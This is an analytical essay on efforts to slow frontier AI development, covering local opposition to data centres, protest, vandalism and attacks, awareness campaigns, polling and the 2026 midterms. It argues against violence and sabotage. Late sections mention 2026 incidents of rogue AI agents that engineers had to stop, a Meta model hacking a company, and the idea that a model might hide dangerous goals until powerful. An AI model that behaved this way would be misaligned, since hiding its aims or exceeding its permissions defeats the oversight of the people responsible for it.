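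Trump has taken the developers' side. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews of data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and in August 2026 he wrote that communities opposing them would "end up being backwards and poor". On 3 December he signed a law to streamline federal permits for infrastructure. Hunter points out that data centres seldom need federal permits, so the law will help mainly with the power plants that supply them. In an executive order from December 2025, Trump sought to override state laws on AI but, as Mondaq notes, told officials not to propose overriding lawful state rules on data-centre infrastructure. State and local governments therefore keep most of the authority over sites.

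Developers have responded by changing their designs and fighting refusals. TechSpot describes on-site power plants and cooling systems that reuse water, though neighbours may also object to a gas plant. Developers have begun to win some of these fights, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Uko (2026) reported in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment was still rising in September.

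### What the places gain and lose

Maine's veto shows what a community can give up by blocking a data centre. Mills wanted an exemption for a $550 million project at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. According to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*, she argued that it would bring more than 800 construction jobs, 100 well-paid permanent jobs and substantial property tax. One permanent job for every $5.5 million invested is very few for a project of that size, but a small town that has lost its mill may still want them. The tax revenue is probably the larger benefit, unless the town has waived much of it to attract the developer. Mills later signed a law that bars data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

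A data centre's effects on local people depend on its site. A 100-megawatt data centre may use about 2 million litres of water a day, according to an International Energy Agency figure in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Using that much water is a serious burden in a dry county but a minor one beside a large river. Households may also have to pay for new power lines through their bills.

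A community that refuses a data centre may still be affected by one built nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Superior's council has no say over Hermantown's decision. If the project goes ahead, Hermantown will collect the property tax, while Superior may share the noise and the strain on the grid. When a developer could build just over the boundary instead, a community can protect its residents better by approving a project with conditions than by refusing it. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for instance, now require financial guarantees from developers that receive tax incentives.

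Turning away a data centre does rather little to slow AI compared with what the town loses. The town permanently loses the project's jobs and revenue, while the developer may lose only a few weeks of progress. But residents who expect the data centre to leave them worse off benefit from the refusal whatever happens to AI, so they may give up nothing by causing the delay.

### Whether construction would move abroad

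Critics argue that moratoria push construction into countries with weaker rules, so the world gets the same AI with dirtier power and less oversight. This objection is weak against local moratoria, because a developer that loses one American site will usually find it easier to try another state than another country. CBRE found that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in data-centre construction, which shows how readily building shifts within the United States, although power shortages may explain the change just as well as opposition does.

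The argument is much stronger against a national moratorium, which would leave American developers unable to expand at home. They would still need years to build at the same scale abroad and might meet resistance there too, since Data Center Watch now tracks campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. The US government could also use its export controls to stop developers from moving chips abroad. Without that step, a national moratorium might delay developers by a year or two and then leave much of the newest compute in other countries. American law would still bind the companies, but inspectors would find it harder to visit the sites, and a host government could seize the machines or steal the models.

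Foreign developers would also gain ground. If American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in a little over three years, based on Parrack's figure of a ninefold American lead. American compute would still grow somewhat under a moratorium on new buildings, because developers could finish projects already under way and put newer chips into old data centres. The United States could therefore keep its lead in compute through a national moratorium of about a year, but keeping it through a much longer one would require China to accept a similar limit.

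## Disruptive protest, sabotage and violence

Planning objections are a lawful way to obstruct AI. Some opponents have gone further by blocking doors, breaking windows or, in a few cases, attacking people. Commentators often treat all of this as a single wave of anti-AI anger, but the acts differ enormously in the harm they do, and the groups behind the mildest ones reject the worst. They fall into four kinds:

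- Peaceful disruption interrupts a developer, or draws attention to it, without hurting anyone else or damaging anything. Examples are blockades, occupations and hunger strikes.
- Property damage means breaking or defacing things without targeting people.
- Covert sabotage by individuals is secret interference with a developer's work by someone who has no state behind them.
- Violence against people includes attempts to injure or kill, and threats to do so.

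As of December 2026, there is no documented case of any of these delaying frontier AI.

### Blockades, occupations and hunger strikes

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, describes itself as nonviolent and wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025). On 22 February 2025 its members chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. When they refused to move, officers cited them and cut the chain.

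That day was a Saturday, so the blockade probably kept few people from their work. A weekday blockade would have little more effect. A developer that lost a tenth of its research labour for a whole day would lose about an hour and twenty minutes of progress, according to Tadepalli's formula for research speed. The real loss would be smaller, because employees can work from home and AI models now do part of the research.

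The blockade had much longer consequences for the protesters. The court planned to try three of them in November 2025 but postponed the trial, and police jailed one, Guido Reichstadter, for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI (Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*). In June 2026, a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her 14-day sentence came to about a week in jail after credit for time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* includes an interview with Kaufmyn from jail and presents her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting AI development.

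Kaufmyn's jail sentence attracted far more attention than her trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend Stop AI's press conference on the day she was due in court, according to its article *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). In August, news outlets as far away as Israel reported her sentence.

Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to AI development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi had found a short protest by the campaign group PauseAI too easy to ignore, he explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

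There is no sign that either company changed its work because of the hunger strikes. Amodei publicly supported a slower pace in 2026, but he gave other reasons.

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of a Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Police ended the occupation after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the occupation. OpenAI does not train models at the lobbying office, so the occupation could have slowed AI development only by persuading people.

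### Property damage and secret sabotage

In mid-September 2026, vandals smashed windows and sprayed anti-AI graffiti at a Montreal building belonging to Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. They also damaged the nearby offices of an AI company. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police believed about ten people had taken part. Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

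"Ransacked" seems too strong a word for broken windows and graffiti, and there is no documented delay to research at either site. Mila was also an odd target for anyone hoping to slow frontier AI, because it is a research institute that does not build frontier models, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI.

People have also interfered with driverless taxis in several American cities, and plots against 5G towers and other infrastructure have risen sharply in the United States and Canada. Such damage can cost companies money and put the public at risk, but it does not affect the training of frontier models.

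No individual is publicly known to have secretly sabotaged a frontier developer to slow AI. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a successful saboteur would stay hidden and a company might not disclose the sabotage.

The nearest case involves alleged eavesdropping. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer after the company found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, notes that the authorities have not alleged a motive or direction by a foreign government. No plea has been reported, and he is presumed innocent. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

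Even a saboteur with good intentions could make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers and capabilities researchers at a developer share computers, code and models, so secretly damaging one group's work could easily harm the other's. Colleagues would also have to wonder whether a model was misbehaving on its own or because someone had tampered with it.

### Attacks and threats against people

On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, and left a note opposing data centres. Gibson had supported a proposal to build one in a residential neighbourhood. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that the shooting woke him. There is no documented delay to the data centre as a result of the shooting.

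Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, burning an exterior gate. Less than an hour afterwards, the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was injured at either place.

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. They allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying an anti-AI document that called for killing AI executives and investors. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026). In July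 a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

There is no documented delay to OpenAI's work from this attack either.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities linked to Sam Kirchner, a member of Stop AI. Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Nobody in the group had seen him since when Kaufmyn's trial began. At her press conference, Kaufmyn said the group was worried about him and asked him to get in touch.

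In June 2026 the authorities foiled a plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The National reports that, according to the Department of Justice, opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives.

### What is known about motives

Only the peaceful protesters' motives are certain, because they announced them, and those motives were mixed. Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that AI might eventually kill everyone, but also spoke about surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza. The students in Washington were worried about work, drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections.

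No court has yet established that concern about AI motivated any of the violent acts. The evidence is strongest in the Altman case, where prosecutors have the defendant's alleged writings about human extinction. The note at Gibson's house opposed data centres, but that opposition could reflect concerns ranging from noise to superintelligence. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that the allegations in both April cases have not yet been decided in court, and that two incidents do not amount to a unified movement.

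The distinction has practical consequences. If the gunman in Indianapolis cared only about a local building, warnings about superintelligence would not have provoked him, but better planning rules might have calmed him. In the Altman case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California wrote in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

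### How a grievance becomes a violent cause

In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, McCabe (2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has suggested how AI could become such a cause. People are adopting AI faster than they adopted the car or the telephone, which leaves them little time to adjust. AI also spreads decisions across so many people and systems that someone who loses a job or a loan can't identify who was responsible, a problem Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap. Technology executives also describe enormous disruption as inevitable, and a few listeners conclude that only violence could change the outcome.

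If this is right, lawful ways of slowing AI should make violence less likely, because they give angry people something else to do. Veilleux-Lepage defended New York's data-centre moratorium partly on these grounds, arguing that a pause for public environmental studies narrows the accountability gap. He also criticised executives who treat regulation as a concession to extremists. His account is plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI, and there have been too few attacks to do so.

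Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, traces the idea back to Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and injured 23 others between 1978 and 1995. They did not noticeably slow technology, since personal computers and the internet spread throughout those years. But Lubrano says that young people who know little about the crimes now share quotations from Kaczynski's writings online.

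GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes extremists whose whole aim is to destroy a technology from those who have added hostility toward technology to an older cause. It also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions in general might be more likely to report both. Very few people who express support for violence in a survey ever commit any.

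Campaigners who warn about extinction still have to consider how their warnings might affect a desperate listener. According to The Soufan Center, the man who attacked Altman's home seems to have gone from interest in AI safety to fear of extinction to approval of martyrdom. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI and posted regularly on its online forum, but the group disowned the attack. Many millions of people have now heard that AI could kill everyone, and this is the only serious attack so far linked to that fear, so the warning very rarely leads to violence. But even a very rare reaction will happen more often as more people hear the warning.

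### Security and surveillance

Companies can pay to protect their executives. SpaceX disclosed that it had paid $4 million in a year to Elon Musk's security firm, double the amount two years earlier, according to AlterNet. Large AI companies are also hiring counter-terrorism specialists. These sums are trivial for companies that spend billions on chips, so the cost of security will not slow AI.

Local officials have much less protection than executives. Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to them as executives become harder to reach, because a councillor is easy to identify and represents the point where a distant AI project becomes a local decision. The Soufan Center's survey of online posts already found some of the most threatening language in disputes over particular data centres. In the survey, violent posts were a small but growing share of the total, and most of them threatened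 buildings.

Such intimidation undermines lawful opposition to data centres as well as support for them. Many councillors have voted to block data centres in 2026, and a frightened council may stop holding open meetings or lose its more moderate members. Opponents who win a vote after a shooting will find it harder to convince people that the council decided freely.

American law enforcement agencies have begun writing intelligence reports about anti-technology extremism. Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees "AI Criticism" as Domestic Terrorism* reports that More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation, appears in such reports merely for covering the effects of a data centre in Georgia. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund sees this as part of a long history of official suspicion of protest. The headline goes too far, because a mention in an intelligence report does not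 mean that an agency considers a journalist a terrorist. But people may stay away from a planning meeting if they think attending will put them in a police file.

The label "anti-technology extremism" is part of the problem, because it could cover a bomber, a vandal and someone who wants a stricter planning law. The National quotes both Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warning against treating organised opposition to data centres, or calls for regulation, as extremism. Police would do better to classify people by what they do or plan to do, since a threat to kill someone is equally serious whatever the motive.

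Krištopaitytė reported on 10 September 2026, in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists and listed activism as a "global threat". After the events of April, any AI company has good reason to look for people who are planning violence. Monitoring people because they campaign against the company is much harder to defend, since it would discourage lawful protest and fit poorly with Anthropic's own request for outside scrutiny of the industry. Outsiders could judge such a system better if the company published who it monitors, what information it keeps and whether it shares it with the police.

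### The case against violence

The main campaign groups reject violence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned it after OpenAI's lockdown in 2025. PauseAI also forbids its members to do anything illegal, which rules out blockades like Stop AI's. *Transformer* predicts that the movement will divide over peaceful lawbreaking.

The moral argument against violence follows from the campaigners' own complaint that a few people developing AI are risking everyone else's lives without their consent. Someone who throws a firebomb at a house or shoots into one does the same on a smaller scale. The victims may include guards, neighbours and children who have nothing to do with AI.

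The strategic arguments against violence are just as strong. A developer can replace an executive, its computers keep running in the meantime, and its rivals are only months behind. Violence can also discredit people who had nothing to do with it. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, told *Transformer* that violent acts can "bring the whole movement down". Confrontational protest sometimes helps a movement's moderates by drawing attention to its subject, but this supports blockades at most, not violence.

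An attacker would also threaten many people who want AI to slow down, including some of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Employees who fear for their families will probably be less willing to speak publicly, and colleagues under threat tend to unite against outsiders.

### Whether extreme stakes justify more than protest

At Kaufmyn's press conference, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, argued for going beyond ordinary protest to direct but nonviolent action. He said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and that everyone else is supposed to accept it without resisting. In full, his argument is that the companies' leaders admit their work could kill everyone, that nobody else has agreed to the risk, and that people may defend themselves against a threat to their lives even if the law would normally forbid it.

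Kaufmyn's lawyer planned a similar argument in court, using the necessity defence, which excuses a crime that prevents a more serious harm. The defence team also subpoenaed Altman, who once said that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us", but a judge quashed the subpoena. The jury was not convinced that fear of superintelligence excused the blockade, according to ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026).

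The premises of the necessity argument are stronger than the verdict might suggest. Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But California's necessity defence also requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, and the argument is weakest on this point. In 2026 the government took a leading model off the market within hours, a state halted large data centres, and legislators drafted a cap on research compute. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these risks and are often very concerned when they do, so campaigners can't claim to have run out of lawful options.

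Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 may well be right that legislators are too slow, but that supports breaking the law only if doing so works faster. Chaining a door or injuring an executive does not remove the danger, as disarming a gunman would, because it leaves every model and data centre as it was.

The size of the stakes does not justify an attack either. If billions of lives are at risk, even a tiny change in the danger matters a great deal. An attack might reduce the danger, but it could also increase it, for instance by discrediting the campaign for regulation or pushing developers into secrecy. Nobody can estimate such small effects well enough to know which is larger, whereas the harm to the victims is close to certain.

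Letting individuals decide when to use force is also a problem because sincere, well-informed people disagree about the risk from AI by a factor of ten or more. If everyone may use force based on their own estimate, the most alarmed person decides for everyone else. The same rule would allow someone who believes that AI will soon cure cancer to attack the people delaying it. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this problem by leaving force to governments enforcing an international agreement.

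These objections are much weaker against peaceful disruption. A sit-in does little harm, and protesters who break the law openly and accept the penalty leave the final decision to everyone else. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she would accept the consequences and only wanted to get the message out. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, thought the blockade had endangered public safety, and chaining a door is riskier than sitting in front of one. But a safer blockade would have served Kaufmyn's purpose just as well, because its value depended on how many people it persuaded.

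## Campaigns to raise public awareness

Kaufmyn went to jail to get attention, but most people campaigning for a slowdown stay within the law. They write open letters and books, make videos, collect signatures and meet legislators. They try to reach the public, who can vote and put pressure on their representatives; officials, who can write rules; and AI workers, who can leave or change what their companies do.

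A campaign aimed at the public slows AI development only if six things all happen. People have to hear the message (exposure), accept it (belief), care about it more than about other issues (priority) and do something about it (action). Officials then have to respond with a rule (policy), and the rule has to make dangerous capabilities arrive later (delay).

Persuading the other audiences can slow development in fewer steps. A convinced chief executive can slow the company down without a law, and a legislator can draft a bill without waiting for public pressure, though the bill will struggle to pass without public support.

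### The main campaigns

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause drew wide attention and more than 30,000 signatures, but this support did not lead to action by any leading developer to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and drew a more varied group of supporters. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that more than a thousand public figures from across the political spectrum had signed. The institute made public support a condition for lifting the ban, so public opinion is part of the demand as well as a way of winning it.

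A month earlier, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that explains to general readers why they should expect extinction. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht took the book and the media tour as signs that AI safety advocates, who had mostly worked out of public view, were now trying to build a popular movement.

PauseAI, founded in 2023, organises lawful protests and local groups. Its protests have often been very small. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, explained that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", Transformer reported. A 2026 march in London drew a broader crowd. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes marchers who had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, although it had dominated the headlines.

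ControlAI concentrates on legislators. It began its *Superintelligence Campaign* in June 2024, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful models. Its founder says that most people he meets in Congress have not heard of the risks, which suggests that lack of awareness is still the main obstacle there. A meeting can inform them with little effort, and everyone it reaches has a vote on legislation.

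The campaign with the largest potential audience is Team Human. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) introduced it in October in *AISN #83* as a movement for an international agreement to slow AI. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises online creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers, including Mark Rober, who has the most at 83 million. The actual audience is smaller, because many viewers subscribe to several of these channels and some subscribers may never see the appeal. The campaign asks signatories for their postal codes so it can send each signature to the right representative, who should find signatures from constituents harder to ignore than a national total.

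The campaign group WeMove Europe started a petition with PauseAI in August 2026. The petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), asks the European Union to make companies prove that their most powerful models are safe before building or releasing them, to stop work on models with dangerous capabilities, and to lead efforts towards a temporary pause until there is a global treaty. WeMove Europe can promote the petition to its community of more than 700,000 people.

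### Support for a slowdown

Most Americans already tell pollsters they favour slowing AI. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The results came out almost as soon as Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the resignation can't explain much of that support.

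The answer depends on the alternatives on offer. In June, the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results, with a margin of error of 4.2 points:

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
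| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on models more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Local data centres with safeguards | A ban on local data centres | 47% | 38% |

Voters prefer a ban to no rules by a wide margin, but they prefer safety standards to a ban by three to one. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Voters seem to want developers to meet a condition more than they want a halt. Campaigners who demand a pause might therefore win a law on standards instead, which would slow AI only to the extent that the standards were hard to meet.

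Voters seem willing to accept some delay. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025).

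Some of this support is probably shallow. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with its advance, so at least 42% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but someone who is busy keeping up with AI may not put much effort into slowing it.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

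Public support gives a politician little reason to act unless voters also care about the issue, and their concern is much weaker than their support. Polls measure priority in different ways. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, while the other surveys in the table gave respondents a list or a particular issue to rate. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff what they thought would matter to voters.

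| Question | Sample | AI or technology | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country, in their own words (Gallup, July) | 1,200 adults | Less than 0.5% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| Among the most important issues in their vote (AP-NORC, October) | 1,119 adults | 35% | The economy, 85% |
| Extremely important to their vote for Congress (Gallup, October) | Registered voters | Data-centre construction, 30% | The situation in Iran, 47% |
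| Voters' top three issues, as staff saw them (Punchbowl News, April) | Senior congressional staff | AI and data centres, 6% | Inflation and cost of living, 93% |

The 35% in the AP-NORC survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could choose as many issues as they liked and the figure includes people who want AI to go faster. Two-thirds of adults support a slowdown, but if the two surveys are comparable, at most about a third both support one and treat AI as a major issue when they vote. Gallup's open question is a harder test, and hardly anyone mentioned technology in response. Gallup's interviews ended on 19 July, before the AI workers' statement and the August news reports about rogue agents, so the figure may have risen since.

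PauseAI's main reason for building a movement is that a visible, organised constituency changes what politicians can risk doing, even when they already accept the arguments. An organised minority can often achieve more than a large majority focused on other issues, so AI's low rankings among public concerns do not make the task hopeless. But PauseAI would have to recruit that minority from people who are mostly worried about prices.

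### AI in the midterm elections

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether concern about AI affects votes. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran as the leading issues. AI came up mostly in connection with data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by addressing fears about data centres, and then called for a pause on data centres and AI models.

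Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". This fits the results well. Unlike a training run, a data centre is visible to voters, who can name the council that approved it and may pay for it through their electricity bills. Concern about data centres is therefore the easiest kind for campaigners to turn into votes, but refusing individual data centres has so far delayed frontier AI very little.

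The industry prepared early for the elections. In August 2025, supporters including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not. Campaigners for regulation had less money. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced Protect What's Human, a campaign for regulation with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. It named five states, so the total was below $50 million if it spent the money only there.

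A fund of that size can easily deter a legislator from sponsoring an AI bill, since doing so means risking a well-financed opponent over an issue that voters consider a low priority. Changing voters' minds is harder. They rejected data centres in local referendums almost everywhere, despite the industry's money and the president's support for building.

### Which messages persuade people

Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, wording alone changed people's answers. A ban had 57% support when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards.

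The most persuasive message may not lead people to demand measures that slow frontier AI. Someone alarmed about autonomous weapons will probably ask for limits on military AI, which a government could grant without delaying any training run. Of the three creators whom Team Human quotes at greatest length, only one mentions AI models escaping control. Another signed the statement to protect the environment and out of concern for critical thinking and creativity, and the third signed to fight misinformation. All three support the same statement for now, but a government could satisfy two of them with rules on energy use or labelling.

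Leicht expects simple slogans to crowd out workable proposals in a mass movement. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, cites data centres' water use as one topic on which safety researchers and the wider anti-AI movement disagree. Felix de Simone of PauseAI replies that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That rule is sensible for one organisation, but nobody can impose it on a movement. Climate campaigners managed despite their many different grievances because they shared the goal of limiting warming. A slowdown could be the shared goal for AI campaigners, though Hollywood writers and people living near data centres have goals of their own.

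### Campaigns or incidents

Calls to slow AI became far more prominent in 2026, with most of the change coming within weeks of that summer's agent incidents. Campaigners want some of the credit, but they had already been making the same argument for three years.

Public support for slowing AI seems to have changed little since 2023. Public Citizen cites a poll from that year in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down. The Ipsos figure from March 2026 and the Data for Progress figure from September are about as high, although the questions differed. Early in 2026, voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned than excited about AI by 55% to 19%, according to AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). In June the institute found 56% to 18% among likely voters nationally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*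 reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points during the year, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Since most voters already preferred to slow AI down in 2023, neither the campaigns nor the incidents seem to have created that majority.

The people who changed their minds were mainly AI workers, company heads and politicians. Amodei did not cite any campaign among his reasons for changing his. Other insiders spoke up after Coxon's resignation, which Perrigo credits in *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) with drawing attention to AI safety. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the risk from present models is low, but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The newest campaigns came after the incidents and relied on them. For example, WeMove Europe's petition opens with the news that one of Meta's models had hacked a real company.

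Incidents and visible progress therefore probably caused most of the shift in 2026, and insiders' warnings probably made it spread. The earlier campaigns probably still influenced what people asked for. The ideas of a pause and a ban on superintelligence were already familiar when politicians suddenly wanted to act, and the Sanders–Casar bill contains both. Without the campaigns, the incidents might have led only to better security at the companies concerned. Nobody can measure the campaigns' contribution, because no comparable country had the incidents without the campaigns.

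### Accidents as warnings

If incidents persuade people better than campaigns do, a campaigner might conclude that the best strategy is to wait for accidents and use them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have proposed something close to this. As Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents*, the reasoning is that people will support a ban on advanced AI research only if they can see the harm AI does. Ordinary safety work prevents small accidents that might have served as warnings and led to a ban, so it could raise the risk of extinction. It might therefore be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

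Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let others come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never pass or might turn out to be unnecessary. They also object that accidents are unpredictable. A company can describe a small one as a technical fault it has already fixed, while a very large one may come too late. Their most serious objection is that there may be no warning at all, because a model with dangerous goals might hide them by behaving well until it was powerful enough to act on them.

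The events of 2026 weaken the last objection, because the warnings came while OpenAI's agents were still weak enough for engineers to stop them. The objection about technical faults was also only partly right, because OpenAI went beyond repairs and promised to admit outside evaluators. A more capable model might still hide its intentions better, and the lack of further incidents would then falsely reassure people.

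Nobody had to allow these accidents deliberately. Campaigners who publicise an accident after it happens do no harm, and they can support safety work at the same time. Sterri and Skjelbred add that supporting it has a practical benefit, because people will not listen to a campaigner who could have helped to prevent an accident and chose not to. The permissible version of the strategy is therefore to have a proposal ready and wait for an accident. But campaigners cannot control the timing, and a legislature that takes a year to respond may still be debating the last accident when the next one happens.

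### Workers' anger over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build on anger about jobs. They expect it to work as follows:

1. AI replaces many workers quickly, or makes them expect to be replaced.
2. Retraining takes time, and some people see no point in it if AI may soon do the new job as well. Unemployment and anger spread.
3. Unions organise the anger, and small businesses that also stand to lose may join them.
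4. Labour movements in many countries demand a ban on frontier AI research, which governments sign and enforce.

Job losses are harder to dismiss than a software fault, and unions have more members, money and cross-border experience than AI safety groups do. The speed of automation matters in this account because, if it is gradual, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills.

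There is some evidence that Americans are becoming more worried about AI's economic effects. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. In February 2026, 46% of voters told Data for Progress that AI would probably hurt the economy, up nine points since December. Both figures rose faster than general concern about AI. In June 2025, an analysis in Waging Nonviolence (2025) had found that grievances over AI were still fragmented and that people were more infatuated with the technology than afraid of it. But workers who fear for their jobs are still a minority, and only 1% of adults named unemployment as the country's biggest problem in July 2026.

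The proposal's short-term implications are its most troubling part. Because workers have to "feel the pain", Sterri and Skjelbred suggest it might make sense to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. They call this ethically dubious, but less so than allowing accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice. But a firm that automates to cut costs isn't trying to make its former workers suffer, whereas campaigners who block unemployment support to make people angrier are using those people. The usual defence of automation, that nearly everyone gains in the long run, does not apply to these campaigners.

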